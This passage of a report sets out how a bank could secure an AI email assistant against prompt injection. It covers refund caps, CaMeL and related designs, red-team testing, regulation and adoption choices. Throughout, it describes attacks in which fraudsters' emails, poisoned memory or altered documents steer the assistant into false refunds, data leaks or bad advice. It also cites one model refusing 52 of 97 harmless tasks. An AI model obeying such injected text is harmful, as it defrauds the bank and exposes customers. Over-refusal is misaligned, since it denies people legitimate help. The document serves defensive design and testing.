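The limit holds only if code enforces both numbers. If 200 is just the number of refunds the bank usually pays, a fraudster can obtain thousands more. The software has to count refunds across all running copies of the assistant and keep the count where the assistant can't change it, and the assistant must have no other tool that can move money.

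The limit is also daily, so a fraud that went unnoticed for a year could cost £3.65 million. The bank could lower that figure by letting the software refund a fee only if it appears in the ledger, only once, and only to the account that paid it. A fraudster with five accounts, each charged a £20 fee, could then take £100. Goodwill payments and unusual claims would go to a clerk.

A daily limit creates a small weakness, because an attacker can use up the 200 refunds and make genuine customers wait. Limiting each customer to one automatic refund per month makes this harder.

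The refund cap doesn't protect customers' records. A fraudster who learns a customer's balance and address can phone them, pretending to be the bank, and may steal far more than £50. To prevent this, the software that runs the search should take the customer number from a secure login and ignore any number the model supplies. An email's sender address can't replace the login, because senders can forge it. With this control, even a model that follows a fraudster's instructions can search only the records of the person who wrote to it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends much the same for a shop's customer service chatbot.

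False advice is harder to limit. The assistant replies to whoever wrote the email, so a fraudster who puts an instruction in his own email gets the bad advice himself. The danger is that he can influence the reply to another customer, through a false note in memory, an altered policy document, or text he persuades the customer to paste into an email. That reply might tell the customer to move £40,000 of savings into a "safe" account. Code can block drafts that contain a link, telephone number or account number that isn't on the bank's list. It can't recognise every false statement about the bank's policies, so the bank should use fixed wording, or a clerk, for subjects where a wrong answer is expensive.

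Clerks are an imperfect safeguard. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that even careful ones can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Code can remove those characters before the clerk sees the draft.

### Giving the model only the customer's privileges

Under the privilege rule that David C passes on, a model holds only the privileges of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An assistant can still be useful under this rule. Customers may look at their own records and ask for refunds, so the assistant may do both on their behalf. Separate software then decides on the refund request, as it would if the customer had filled in a form on the website. A fraudster who injects an instruction can do nothing that he couldn't have done by logging in, so the bank doesn't need to detect the injection.

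If a customer's email quotes a letter from a shop, the model should have only the privileges that the customer and the shop share, because nobody can tell which text influenced the model. This restriction must last as long as the text stays in the prompt. It must also apply to any note saved to memory, or the attacker can simply wait for the next session, when the restriction is gone. When a clerk asks for a summary of an email, the model should lose the clerk's privileges while it reads the email.

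The rule does not stop customers from lying. They can also falsely claim on a web form that the bank charged them twice, so the refund software still has to check the ledger.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the email

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, lets an assistant use powerful tools while it handles untrusted text. It develops Willison's 2023 dual-LLM pattern, which uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, and the privileged model refers to the answers by label without receiving their contents.

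Debenedetti and colleagues found a flaw in this. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notes that makes the quarantined model return the attacker's address as Bob's. The assistant follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

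CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's security policies and allows or blocks the call.

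At the bank, the trusted request might be a standing instruction to deal with refund claims. Without seeing any email, the privileged model would write a program with these steps:

1. Fetch the next email.
2. Ask the quarantined model for the date and amount of the disputed fee.
3. Search the sender's account for a matching fee.
4. If there is one, refund it to the account that paid it.
5. Draft a reply.

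A fraudster can change the date and amount, but he can't add a step that sends him other customers' records. If a less carefully written program took the refund's account number from the email, the tag would show where the number came from, and a policy could block the payment.

Computer scientists call the first protection control-flow integrity. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as confining an agent to a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted text can still affect which planned branch the program takes, which *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls branch steering. In that paper's example, an agent that operates a web browser has planned to close any cookie notice, and an advertisement disguised as one gets the agent to click through to the attacker's site.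 At the bank, a false date in an email could lead the program to the branch that pays the refund.

The guarantee also depends on the request being trustworthy. If the bank passes a customer's email to the privileged model as the request, the customer controls the plan.

### What later work found wrong with it

Three groups published criticisms in 2026 that a bank should know about before it relies on CaMeL.

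CaMeL's tracking has gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, note that CaMeL marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not when the secret causes the program to skip that step. The unchanged value can then reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries after a failure, using ordinary code that doesn't track secrets, so an attacker who could see whether each attempt was blocked might learn a secret one yes-or-no answer at a time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example of a related leak, in which the tags track the data but not which branch the program takes.

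Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee fails when one agent gives work to another, even if CaMeL protects each of them. They asked a system of three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. An instruction planted in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The second agent then put the summary into its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the details to an outsider. When they changed the system to send instructions and data between agents separately, none of the attacks in their tests succeeded. The bank would need a similar fix if its assistant passed summaries of emails to a supplier's agent.

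*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that CaMeL's policies judge each tool call separately, as it happens, while some rules cover a whole job. For example, a rule may require every complaint the assistant opens to end in a decision or go to a clerk. The paper's extension to CaMeL checks the entire plan before it runs and asks the model to repair a plan that breaks a rule. It may reject some safe plans because it simplifies loops in the program.

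### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL makes an assistant less capable, partly because the planner has to prepare for emails and records it hasn't seen. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the original CaMeL paper, measured the loss on 112 multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest. The researchers set no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of separating planning from data.

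Policies can reduce task completion by much more. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of 16 simulated banking tasks. Two models completed 32 and 34 of the 48 runs with policies off, but only 18 each with policies on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in a wider set of tests but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. Both papers propose rival systems, so the researchers had less reason to make CaMeL perform well.

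Some of the loss is unavoidable, however. Three of the 16 banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and act on it, for example by paying a bill, which a policy against acting on untrusted text forbids. Garby and colleagues' own system lets the planner approve some uses of untrusted data in advance. It completed 31 to 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where text came from can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file.

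*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that we should also judge such designs by how much an agent can do without asking for approval. An assistant that completes 95 per cent of refunds but consults a clerk about each one saves the bank little work.

A bank may lose less than these tests suggest, because its assistant repeats one narrow job. A programmer can write the plan once, test it, and leave the model to read emails and draft replies.

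### Simpler designs for a narrow job

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to be reliably secure, but that agents built for one application can be. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to approach this.

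| Design pattern | How it works | Possible use at the bank | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Open a refund form or send a link to a statement | Trigger the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Read an account, then draft a reply | Change what the draft contains |
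| Map-reduce | A separate model call handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Mark each email as a refund claim or not | Get his own email marked wrongly |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads | Extract a date without showing the planner the email | Falsify the date |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that handles the data, as in CaMeL | Process a claim from start to finish | Falsify values the program uses |
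| Context minimisation | The software removes the customer's words before the model writes its answer | Draft a reply from the ledger alone | Influence which ledger entry the model receives |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. The bank could have one model read the email and fill in a form with three boxes for the type of request (chosen from a list), the amount and the date. Ordinary code would check the form against the ledger and decide on the refund. A second model would draft the reply from the form and the ledger entry, without seeing the email.

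A fraudster can still get false entries onto the form, but the form has nowhere to put an instruction. The second model can't respond to anything that didn't fit on the form, such as a bereavement, so the list of request types needs an "other" option that sends the request to a clerk.

### Testing what remains

The bank should test the code and the model separately. To test the code, it replaces the model with a script that always does what an attacker wants. The script requests a refund of £51, a 201st refund, a payment to a new account and another customer's records. The software should reject every request. If any request succeeds, the code has an error, which the bank should fix before paying skilled testers.

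Those testers then attack the complete assistant, focusing on harms that the code can't rule out, such as refunds for false claims, misleading replies and false notes in memory. ETSI requires testing before deployment and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. The bank should show the testers the design, because an attacker may learn it.

The test report should separate attacks that the design makes impossible from those that could have succeeded. Garby and colleagues sorted 144 combinations of task and attack, and in 97 of them the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use. Resisting those attacks shows that the plan is restrictive but doesn't test the security policies. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) relays similar advice from an earlier study to report whether the attacker's goal was feasible and whether the action was available.

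ETSI doesn't specify how many attempts to make, so the bank has to choose a number. For example, for each kind of harm, it might give ten testers, working separately, three days and up to 500 emails each. A test would stop when a tester succeeded and could do so again, or when all ten had run out of time or emails. After a success, the bank would repair the assistant and start ten new campaigns.

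The bank should fix this rule in advance, because otherwise it can keep testing until it gets a good result. If each campaign has a 20 per cent chance of success, ten independent campaigns will all fail about 11 per cent of the time. A bank that ran this ten-campaign test up to ten times without changing anything would have a 68 per cent chance of at least one round in which every campaign failed. It should therefore report every round, including those in which a campaign succeeded.

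The tests should also include ordinary emails, to measure how many genuine customers the assistant turns away. The bank's own past emails are better for this than a public test set. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks from a well-known set of prompt injection tests. They suspect that features of the test environment made it cautious.

### Stating the risk that is left

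Garby and colleagues give a good example of how to report a test in which no attack succeeded. Their system resisted all 141 attacks that had a chance of working, but these were 47 different combinations, each tried three times. They therefore calculate the range for the resistance rate from 47 combinations rather than 141 attempts, which gives 92.4 to 100 per cent.

The bank needs the same kind of range for losses. If ten testing campaigns all fail, the rule for clean trials puts the chance that a similar campaign succeeds between zero and 26 per cent. If the bank also assumes that it will face at most 12 serious campaigns a year and notice each fraud within five days, one success can then cost up to £50,000. The expected loss from refunds is therefore between zero and £156,000 a year (12 × 0.26 × £50,000). If all 12 campaigns succeeded, the bank would lose up to £600,000.

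The number of campaigns is a guess, because nobody has good data on attacks sent by email, and the 26 per cent applies only to attackers like the testers. But writing the assumptions down helps the bank decide what to improve. If the bank checked refunds against the ledger every day and caught each fraud within one day, the top of the range would fall from £156,000 to £31,200. To get the same reduction by testing, it would need 57 clean campaigns instead of ten.

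The other harms need their own entries, because money lost in refunds can't be added to leaked records in any simple way.

| Harm | Limit set by code | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds the bank doesn't owe | £10,000 a day | The software counts every refund, and no other tool moves money |
| Leaked records | Only the sender's own records, through the search tool | The login is secure, and other customers' data can't reach the model by another route |
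| False advice | No links, telephone numbers or account numbers that aren't on the bank's list | Clerks or fixed wording cover the most expensive subjects |

The last row has no upper limit in pounds. If the managers can't accept that, they should restrict what the assistant may write about.

### Logging and testing again

The bank should record the full input to the model, its output and every tool call, including calls that the software blocked. ETSI requires operators to log system and user actions, and recommends analysing the logs for unexpected behaviour. The logs will contain customers' data, so they need protection. They will also contain attackers' emails, so if the bank uses a language model to read them, that model should have no tools.

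How much retesting the assistant needs depends on what has changed. The script that imitates an obedient model takes little work to run, so the bank can run it after every change. A new model, tool or data source justifies another round with skilled testers, and a new tool or data source also means repeating the first three steps. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat their security tests. *AI Insights* adds that tests seldom transfer fully from one model to another, so the bank may have to rewrite some of them. The bank should keep the previous version of the assistant ready in case the new one fails.

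### What the standards add

ETSI (2025) published the first version of its requirements, TS 104 223, in April. That version has 13 principles, divided into 72 trackable items, that cover a system's life from design to disposal. In December, ETSI adopted a new version, EN 304 223, as a full European Standard. The standard is useful for assigning responsibilities because it distinguishes the company that develops a system from the one that operates it. It doesn't set a maximum attack success rate, and ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher risk even after an organisation applies controls.

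The other main frameworks help with particular steps, but they cannot show whether the bank's own refund cap works. The bank can use OWASP's ranking as a checklist in the second step, to find harms it may have forgotten. MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with possible defences, and can help testers plan their attacks. NIST's classification of attacks supplies definitions, and its AI Risk Management Framework covers how an organisation assigns responsibility for risks, measures them and decides what to do about them.

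### Questions for a supplier

ETSI requires an organisation to assess an outside provider before working with it. These questions cover what the bank can't easily find out for itself.

| Question | An adequate answer |
|---|---|
| How often did attacks succeed in your tests? | A rate with its definition, the number of attempts, the exact model version, the safeguards in use, and results from outside testers who adapted their attacks |
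| Which attacks can't you prevent? | A written list of known weaknesses, with advice on limiting the damage |
| What limits apply if the model obeys an attacker? | Limits in ordinary code that the bank can set and test |
| How will you tell us about changes? | Notice in advance, time to test the new version, and continued access to the old one meanwhile |
| What instructions do you add to the model's input? | A copy of them and a record of changes |
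| Where did the model and its training data come from? | Records of their origin, and a digital fingerprint for checking any file the bank downloads |
| What can we log? | Full inputs, outputs and tool calls, including failed calls, in a form the bank can export |
| What will you do after an attack? | A named contact, deadlines, and a duty in the contract to help contain the damage |

David C advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to look for suppliers who understand how their products reduce it. Willison argues that a detector that catches 99 per cent of attacks is not good enough, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1 per cent.

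ETSI requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve, but only recommends that they share test results or offer previews of new versions. The bank should therefore have the contract require both the results and the previews. A large supplier may not agree to that for a small bank. ETSI still allows the bank to use a poorly documented model if it justifies the choice in writing, assesses the risk and adds its own controls. The refund cap and the restriction on searches would still work, because neither depends on the model. The bank could use fixed wording for replies until the supplier provides better evidence.

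## Deciding on large-scale adoption in regulated sectors

A bank can try out an assistant whose model it knows little about if it caps refunds and restricts the search tool. Offering the assistant to every customer is a bigger decision. The bank has to obey the law, customers and other banks may bear part of any loss, and waiting also has drawbacks. None of the main rules in the EU or the United States sets a maximum attack success rate, so managers have to decide how much risk to accept.

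### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. In the IMF staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) call it one of the most comprehensive frameworks of its kind. DORA is binding and covers a firm's information technology in general, so it applies to AI assistants without needing to mention them. A bank must manage the risks of its systems, test those systems, report major incidents and keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers. It also needs a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

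The EU's AI Act is more specific about attacks on AI, but its detailed security duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Developers must make these systems resistant to data poisoning and to inputs designed to cause errors. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by safety law. Handling refunds is not on the list, so the bank's assistant would probably be exempt from these duties even after 2027.

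The model's supplier also has duties under the Act. The European Systemic Risk Board's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) notes that the rules on general-purpose models apply to suppliers outside the EU if they sell there. Suppliers of the most capable models must also protect them against cyberattack. But a model protected against theft can still follow instructions in a fraudster's email.

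American banks have guidance on AI but few binding rules written for it. In April 2026, three agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the same footnote, banks should use their own risk management to choose controls for anything the guidance leaves out, so the exclusion doesn't exempt these systems from supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the footnote the same way. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, though the agencies can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

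The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, was one of the three agencies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), it promised a public request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The US Treasury's framework for AI in financial services, published in February 2026, is voluntary.

Health care has stricter controls than banking in one respect. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to give the Food and Drug Administration a plan for finding and fixing security flaws, along with a list of the software inside. The agency can refuse a device that lacks them. A bank's assistant needs no such approval before it goes live. For power stations and factories, the cybersecurity agencies of several countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, advised in December 2025 against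 letting language models make safety decisions. This advice is not legally binding, but it is firmer than anything US bank supervisors have published about agents.

### What American examiners will look at

After the April guidance, examiners had no document specifically about generative AI. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin issued on 4 November, gave them a framework for evaluating it. The US government now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the term doesn't imply that a system is cleverer than people.

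The OCC's framework (2026) ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The bank's two deployments described at the beginning of this report differ in the same way.

The OCC's framework suggests sorting AI uses into four tiers. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists factors including whether the bank can reverse an action, how much the system can do without a person, and how sensitive its data is. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that Tier 4, the lowest, covers tools under human control with no exposed customer or financial data. Tier 1 is for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or money. Legal 500's *Hallucinated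 Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) adds that messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative fall into Tier 2.

The OCC recognises the attacks described in earlier sections. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists prompt injection, poisoning, model copying and leaks of sensitive data among the threats the OCC names. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may treat an agent's permissions as part of its "attack surface", which is close to what this report calls exposure. The suggested controls include least privilege, limits on how fast an agent can act, and a way to shut it down.

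The OCC also warns that an agent can keep running normally while it does the wrong thing. A monitor that checks only whether the assistant is online would miss a day of fraudulent refunds.

Human approval provides little protection if the reviewer has no time to think. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* says a reviewer needs the expertise, information and authority to reject an action, and that clicking a button may not be meaningful oversight. A clerk who has to review 400 proposed refunds in seven hours has 63 seconds for each, which may be enough to compare a fee with the ledger but not to investigate a complicated claim.

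The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC says banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it. The framework doesn't assign fixed controls to each tier, so two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same assistant. I think its main value to a bank, including a British one the OCC doesn't supervise, is that it sorts uses by consequence, which gives managers a reason to approve one use of a model and refuse another.

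### Most of the 2026 warnings are about attackers

Several public bodies warned about AI and cybersecurity in 2026. Most of their warnings concern criminals or governments using AI to attack ordinary software, and these are not evidence that banks' own AI systems are insecure.

In its July note, for example, the ESRB warns that AI models can find unknown flaws and quickly turn a published fix into an attack by working out which flaw it repairs. The time between the first use of a flaw and widespread automated attacks could shrink from weeks to hours. The ESRB cites a British test that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34 per cent of it on average, and the newest could complete all of it. The ESRB acknowledges that there is little data on how such models perform in real attacks, and its three scenarios of financial disruption are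 hypothetical.

The ESRB says firms may struggle to keep track of where they use AI, particularly inside suppliers' products. This makes an incident harder to manage because a bank, for example, can't switch off an agent it doesn't know it has.

Adrian and colleagues at the IMF likewise worry most about the speed and scale of attacks on software that many firms share. They mention only briefly that weaknesses in AI systems can give attackers more targets. Their note doesn't discuss prompt injection, although the IMF's 2023 note had listed input attacks among the signs of vulnerability. They also cite the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally. In 2024 the Board listed cyber risk and dependence on suppliers among AI's threats to financial stability, and noted that badly governed AI could do harm even without an attacker. It had committed to publishing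 a report by 2026 on sound practices for adopting AI.

The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have been pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The article relies on unnamed sources and doesn't separate attacks that use AI from failures of banks' own systems. It is clearer about the American supervisors, who have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported similar questions in June, also from unnamed sources. These questions are directly about the security of firms' own AI, but they don't show what supervisors have found.

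Faster attacks do give the bank less time to fix flaws in its assistant. The ESRB describes a conflict between installing a fix quickly and testing it properly, since a hasty fix can itself cause an outage. The bank can reduce this conflict by installing fixes to the software around the model, such as the web server or database, the same day, because they need only the scripted test. A new version of the model can wait for skilled testers, unless attackers are already using a flaw in the old one.

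### Why one supplier's failure reaches many banks

Suppose that each of 100 banks has a 1 per cent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one bank a year will have a failure, and the chance of ten or more in the same year is below one in ten million. Now suppose that all 100 use the same supplier and that the only possible cause of failure is a fault at the supplier that affects them all. Each bank's risk and the average number of failures stay the same, but there is now a 1 per cent chance each year that all 100 banks have an AI failure together.

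A bank can't tell how many banks might fail at once by assessing its own assistant, because that requires seeing all the banks' suppliers. The registers required by DORA should help, but the ESRB warns that some institutions don't have to keep one and that the registers may miss suppliers further down the chain. For example, a bank may buy one product for email and another for complaints, and both may run on the same company's model. In the Cambridge survey, three-quarters of financial institutions relied on OpenAI.

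Many institutions can lose the same AI model at once even without a cyberattack. The ESRB reports that Anthropic, citing American export controls, had suspended access to its latest models for all customers by the time of the July note. A European bank that relied on one of those models would lose it on the same day as competitors that used it, and they would all be looking for a replacement at the same time.

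The obvious remedy is a second supplier, which works well against an outage or a legal ban, provided the bank has already tested its assistant with the second model. It works less well against prompt injection, because attacks that work on one model often work on others, as the 2026 competition showed. Having two suppliers also means running two sets of tests and having two companies hold customers' data.

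The harm from a failure shared by many firms depends on what their assistants do. If 100 banks each lost £10,000 a day for five days, they would lose £5 million in total, which would not threaten the financial system. If they all had to switch off their assistants, customers would wait longer for replies. But if the assistants had taken over ordinary payments and nobody could do the work by hand, people might not receive their wages. Adrian and colleagues advise authorities to examine how easily firms could replace a critical supplier. A bank should examine this too before it dismisses the clerks who could take over.

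### Whether insurance would pay

Insurers can cover unlikely losses because they don't usually expect all their customers to claim at once. Customers who share an AI supplier could all claim at once, so insurers have a reason to exclude losses from that supplier or limit what they will pay.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Insurers can choose whether to use them, so two companies with similar assistants may have different cover. General liability insurance mainly covers claims such as injury or property damage. A bank's losses from fraudulent refunds would more likely fall under its crime or cyber policy, so these exclusions wouldn't determine whether it can recover them.

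*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT. The report found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is less alarming than it looks, because there can't have been many such lawsuits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Many of the later ones concern copyright rather than security.

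Not all insurers exclude AI losses, but a bank shouldn't assume that it is covered. It should ask its insurer in writing whether a refund that its AI assistant pays because of a fraudster's email would count as a computer intrusion, a fraud, or a payment the bank authorised. An insurer could plausibly argue that the bank authorised the payment, because the assistant used its own permissions and nobody broke in. Without a clear answer, the bank should plan to pay the loss itself.

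### The case for refusing some jobs

David C's test rules out a language model for any job where the bank couldn't tolerate the residual risk.

The best argument for this position is that some harms have no dependable upper limit. A bank can cap refunds but not what customers lose by following false advice, and it can't retrieve leaked records. Testing can't establish a limit either, because its results apply only to attackers like the testers. For many jobs the bank also has a safer alternative. For example, it can refund a duplicate fee using a web form and a ledger check, without a model.

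Fraudsters deceive bank clerks every day, and a bank that refuses to use AI keeps that risk, so it should measure how often its clerks approve false claims before it calls an assistant dangerous. But an email that fools one copy of an assistant will probably fool the others, and a fraudster can send it a thousand times in an hour. Clerks are harder to deceive at that scale because they differ from one another and become suspicious of a repeated story. Refusing to adopt an assistant is therefore the right policy where a single wording could cause many serious losses before anyone noticed.

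### The case for adopting in stages

There is no good public data on attacks sent to AI assistants by email, so a bank has to use an assistant to learn how often fraudsters attack one. If the bank starts with a few customers and low transaction limits, it can collect this data while capping its losses in advance.

Supervisors seem open to this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank supervisor, asked in a request for information how examiners could tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the agency thinks banks may need room to test new technology before fully integrating it into critical systems.

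The weakness of a staged rollout is that a trial without incident may only show that the assistant wasn't worth attacking. A fraudster gains little by fooling the model while a clerk approves every refund. Once the assistant can issue refunds without approval, he has a reason to try, and months of clean logs from the earlier stage don't show whether an attack would work. The bank therefore needs to pay testers at each stage to attack a version of the assistant that has the permissions planned for the next stage.

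Managers may also find it hard to stop using the assistant. After a year, the clerks may have left and the budget may depend on the savings. A bank that adopts in stages should write down in advance what would make it withdraw a permission, such as a successful attack, an unannounced change of model, or a failure to check refunds on time.

### The case for adopting quickly

Delay can also make a bank less secure, because attackers won't wait for its trials to finish and AI can help find flaws in its software before criminals do. Adrian and colleagues want defences that work at machine speed, and they list uses for AI that include spotting intrusions, sorting alerts and scanning code. In May 2026 the OCC said that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated, but that banks could also use it to defend themselves, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword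 To Banks* (2026).

Some also argue for adoption on commercial grounds. regreport.info's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025) quotes the OCC's warning that a lack of investment in new technology "may present material risks to long-term bank performance". American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the April guidance recognises the risk of not using models. But the guidance excludes generative AI, so it is weak support for rushing into that technology.

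The argument that delay harms security is strong, but it applies only to tools that improve security. A bank that delays a code scanner may leave a flaw for an attacker to find. If it delays an assistant for refunds, it pays its clerks for longer and answers customers more slowly, but its systems are no easier to attack. Managers should be suspicious if someone cites the security risk of delay to justify hurrying a product that does not improve security.

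Even security tools need limits. A program that sorts alerts reads text that attackers wrote, and if it can disconnect servers, an injected instruction might make it shut down part of the bank. It can start by only reporting to engineers and be given the power to act later, once it has proved reliable. For most banks, then, the sensible way to adopt AI quickly is to start with security tools and move them through the stages sooner than other tools.

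### Weighing the cost of waiting against the loss

The three positions differ most in the worst loss they allow. An organisation that refuses to give the assistant a job avoids the assistant's risk but keeps the risk from the clerks who do the job instead. Adoption in stages limits the loss to what the current stage permits. With fast adoption, the worst loss depends on the assistant's permissions, which may be broad if nobody has had time to narrow them.

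Reversibility also matters. The bank may recover some refunds, particularly those it paid into its own customers' accounts, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. It also has to be able to stop using the assistant, which requires trained staff and a working alternative.

Harm to other people is the easiest kind to overlook, because it may never appear in the bank's accounts. A customer whose details leak may lose money to a fraudster months later without knowing how the fraudster got them. The customer didn't choose the assistant and can't test it. I would therefore let the bank risk a limited amount of its own money on refunds before it takes a similar risk with customers' records.

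A bank can estimate the cost of waiting where the only harm is financial. Suppose a clerk who costs £20 an hour spends three minutes approving each refund, and the assistant proposes 200 refunds a day. Letting the assistant pay them without approval would save ten hours a day, or £73,000 a year. The bank compares this saving with its possible losses, assuming as before that it faces 12 serious attack campaigns a year and can lose £10,000 a day until it notices. For simplicity, it also assumes that a clerk would have stopped every fraud.

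If the bank takes five days to notice each fraud, the expected loss exceeds the savings once more than about 12 per cent of attack campaigns succeed. If it notices within one day, the break-even rate is about 61 per cent. Ten test campaigns without a success put the success rate below 26 per cent, which is low enough if the bank notices fraud within one day. With a five-day delay, it would need 24 such campaigns.

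A bank that uses the system for all its customers might need to allow 20,000 refunds a day instead of 200, which would raise the possible loss to £1 million a day. The savings would also grow a hundredfold, so the break-even rates would stay the same. But the larger sums would attract more skilled attackers than the testers the bank had hired. The bank could divide customers into 100 groups, each with its own limit of 200 refunds a day. A fraudster would then need accounts in several groups to take more than £10,000 in a day.

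### Four uses at the bank

| Use | Worst likely result | Can the bank reverse it? | Reasonable decision now | Evidence needed for the next use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal drafting, without tools | A misleading draft, or customer data exposed at the supplier | The draft, but not the exposure | Adopt widely, and keep customers' details out | An obedient model can't reach other customers' records or send data outside |
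| Reading customer email and drafting replies for a clerk | A customer's data reaches a stranger, or a customer follows false advice | No | Adopt in stages, with fixed wording for expensive subjects | Clerks reliably catch false claims planted among real ones |
| Proposing refunds for approval | A clerk approves many false claims | Sometimes | Adopt in stages, with the refund cap already in place | Clean test campaigns, daily checks and a tested shutdown |
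| Paying refunds alone | Losses up to the daily limit until someone notices | Sometimes | Small trial only | For higher limits: clean results from new testers and from audits of real refunds |

Internal drafting belongs in the OCC's lowest tier only if it exposes no customer data. If a clerk pastes a whole letter into a supplier's model, the drafting may no longer belong in that tier, so the bank should either remove the customer's details or have a contract that controls what the supplier does with them.

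Letting the model read customer email is riskier than it looks, even though a clerk still sends every reply, because it lets strangers put text in front of the model and connects that text with account records. The bank should take this step only after the limits on searches and web addresses have passed the scripted test.

The bank can test whether clerks are a real safeguard on proposed refunds by planting false claims in their queue without telling them which ones are planted. If the clerks catch all of 59 planted claims, the rule for clean trials puts the share they miss below 5 per cent, at least for claims of that kind. The bank should run the test at normal speed on a busy day, since clerks would catch more with extra time than they will in practice. It should also stop any refund that a clerk wrongly approves during the test.

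An assistant that pays refunds without human approval would probably be in the OCC's top tier. The evidence needed for a small trial is ten clean campaigns by testers who can use the payment tool, a month of staff checking every refund against the ledger within a day, and a rehearsal in which staff switched the assistant off and handled the claims themselves. The supplier should also have agreed to give notice before changing the model. A bank that can't get that agreement, or can't spare the staff for daily checks, should have a clerk continue to pay the refunds.
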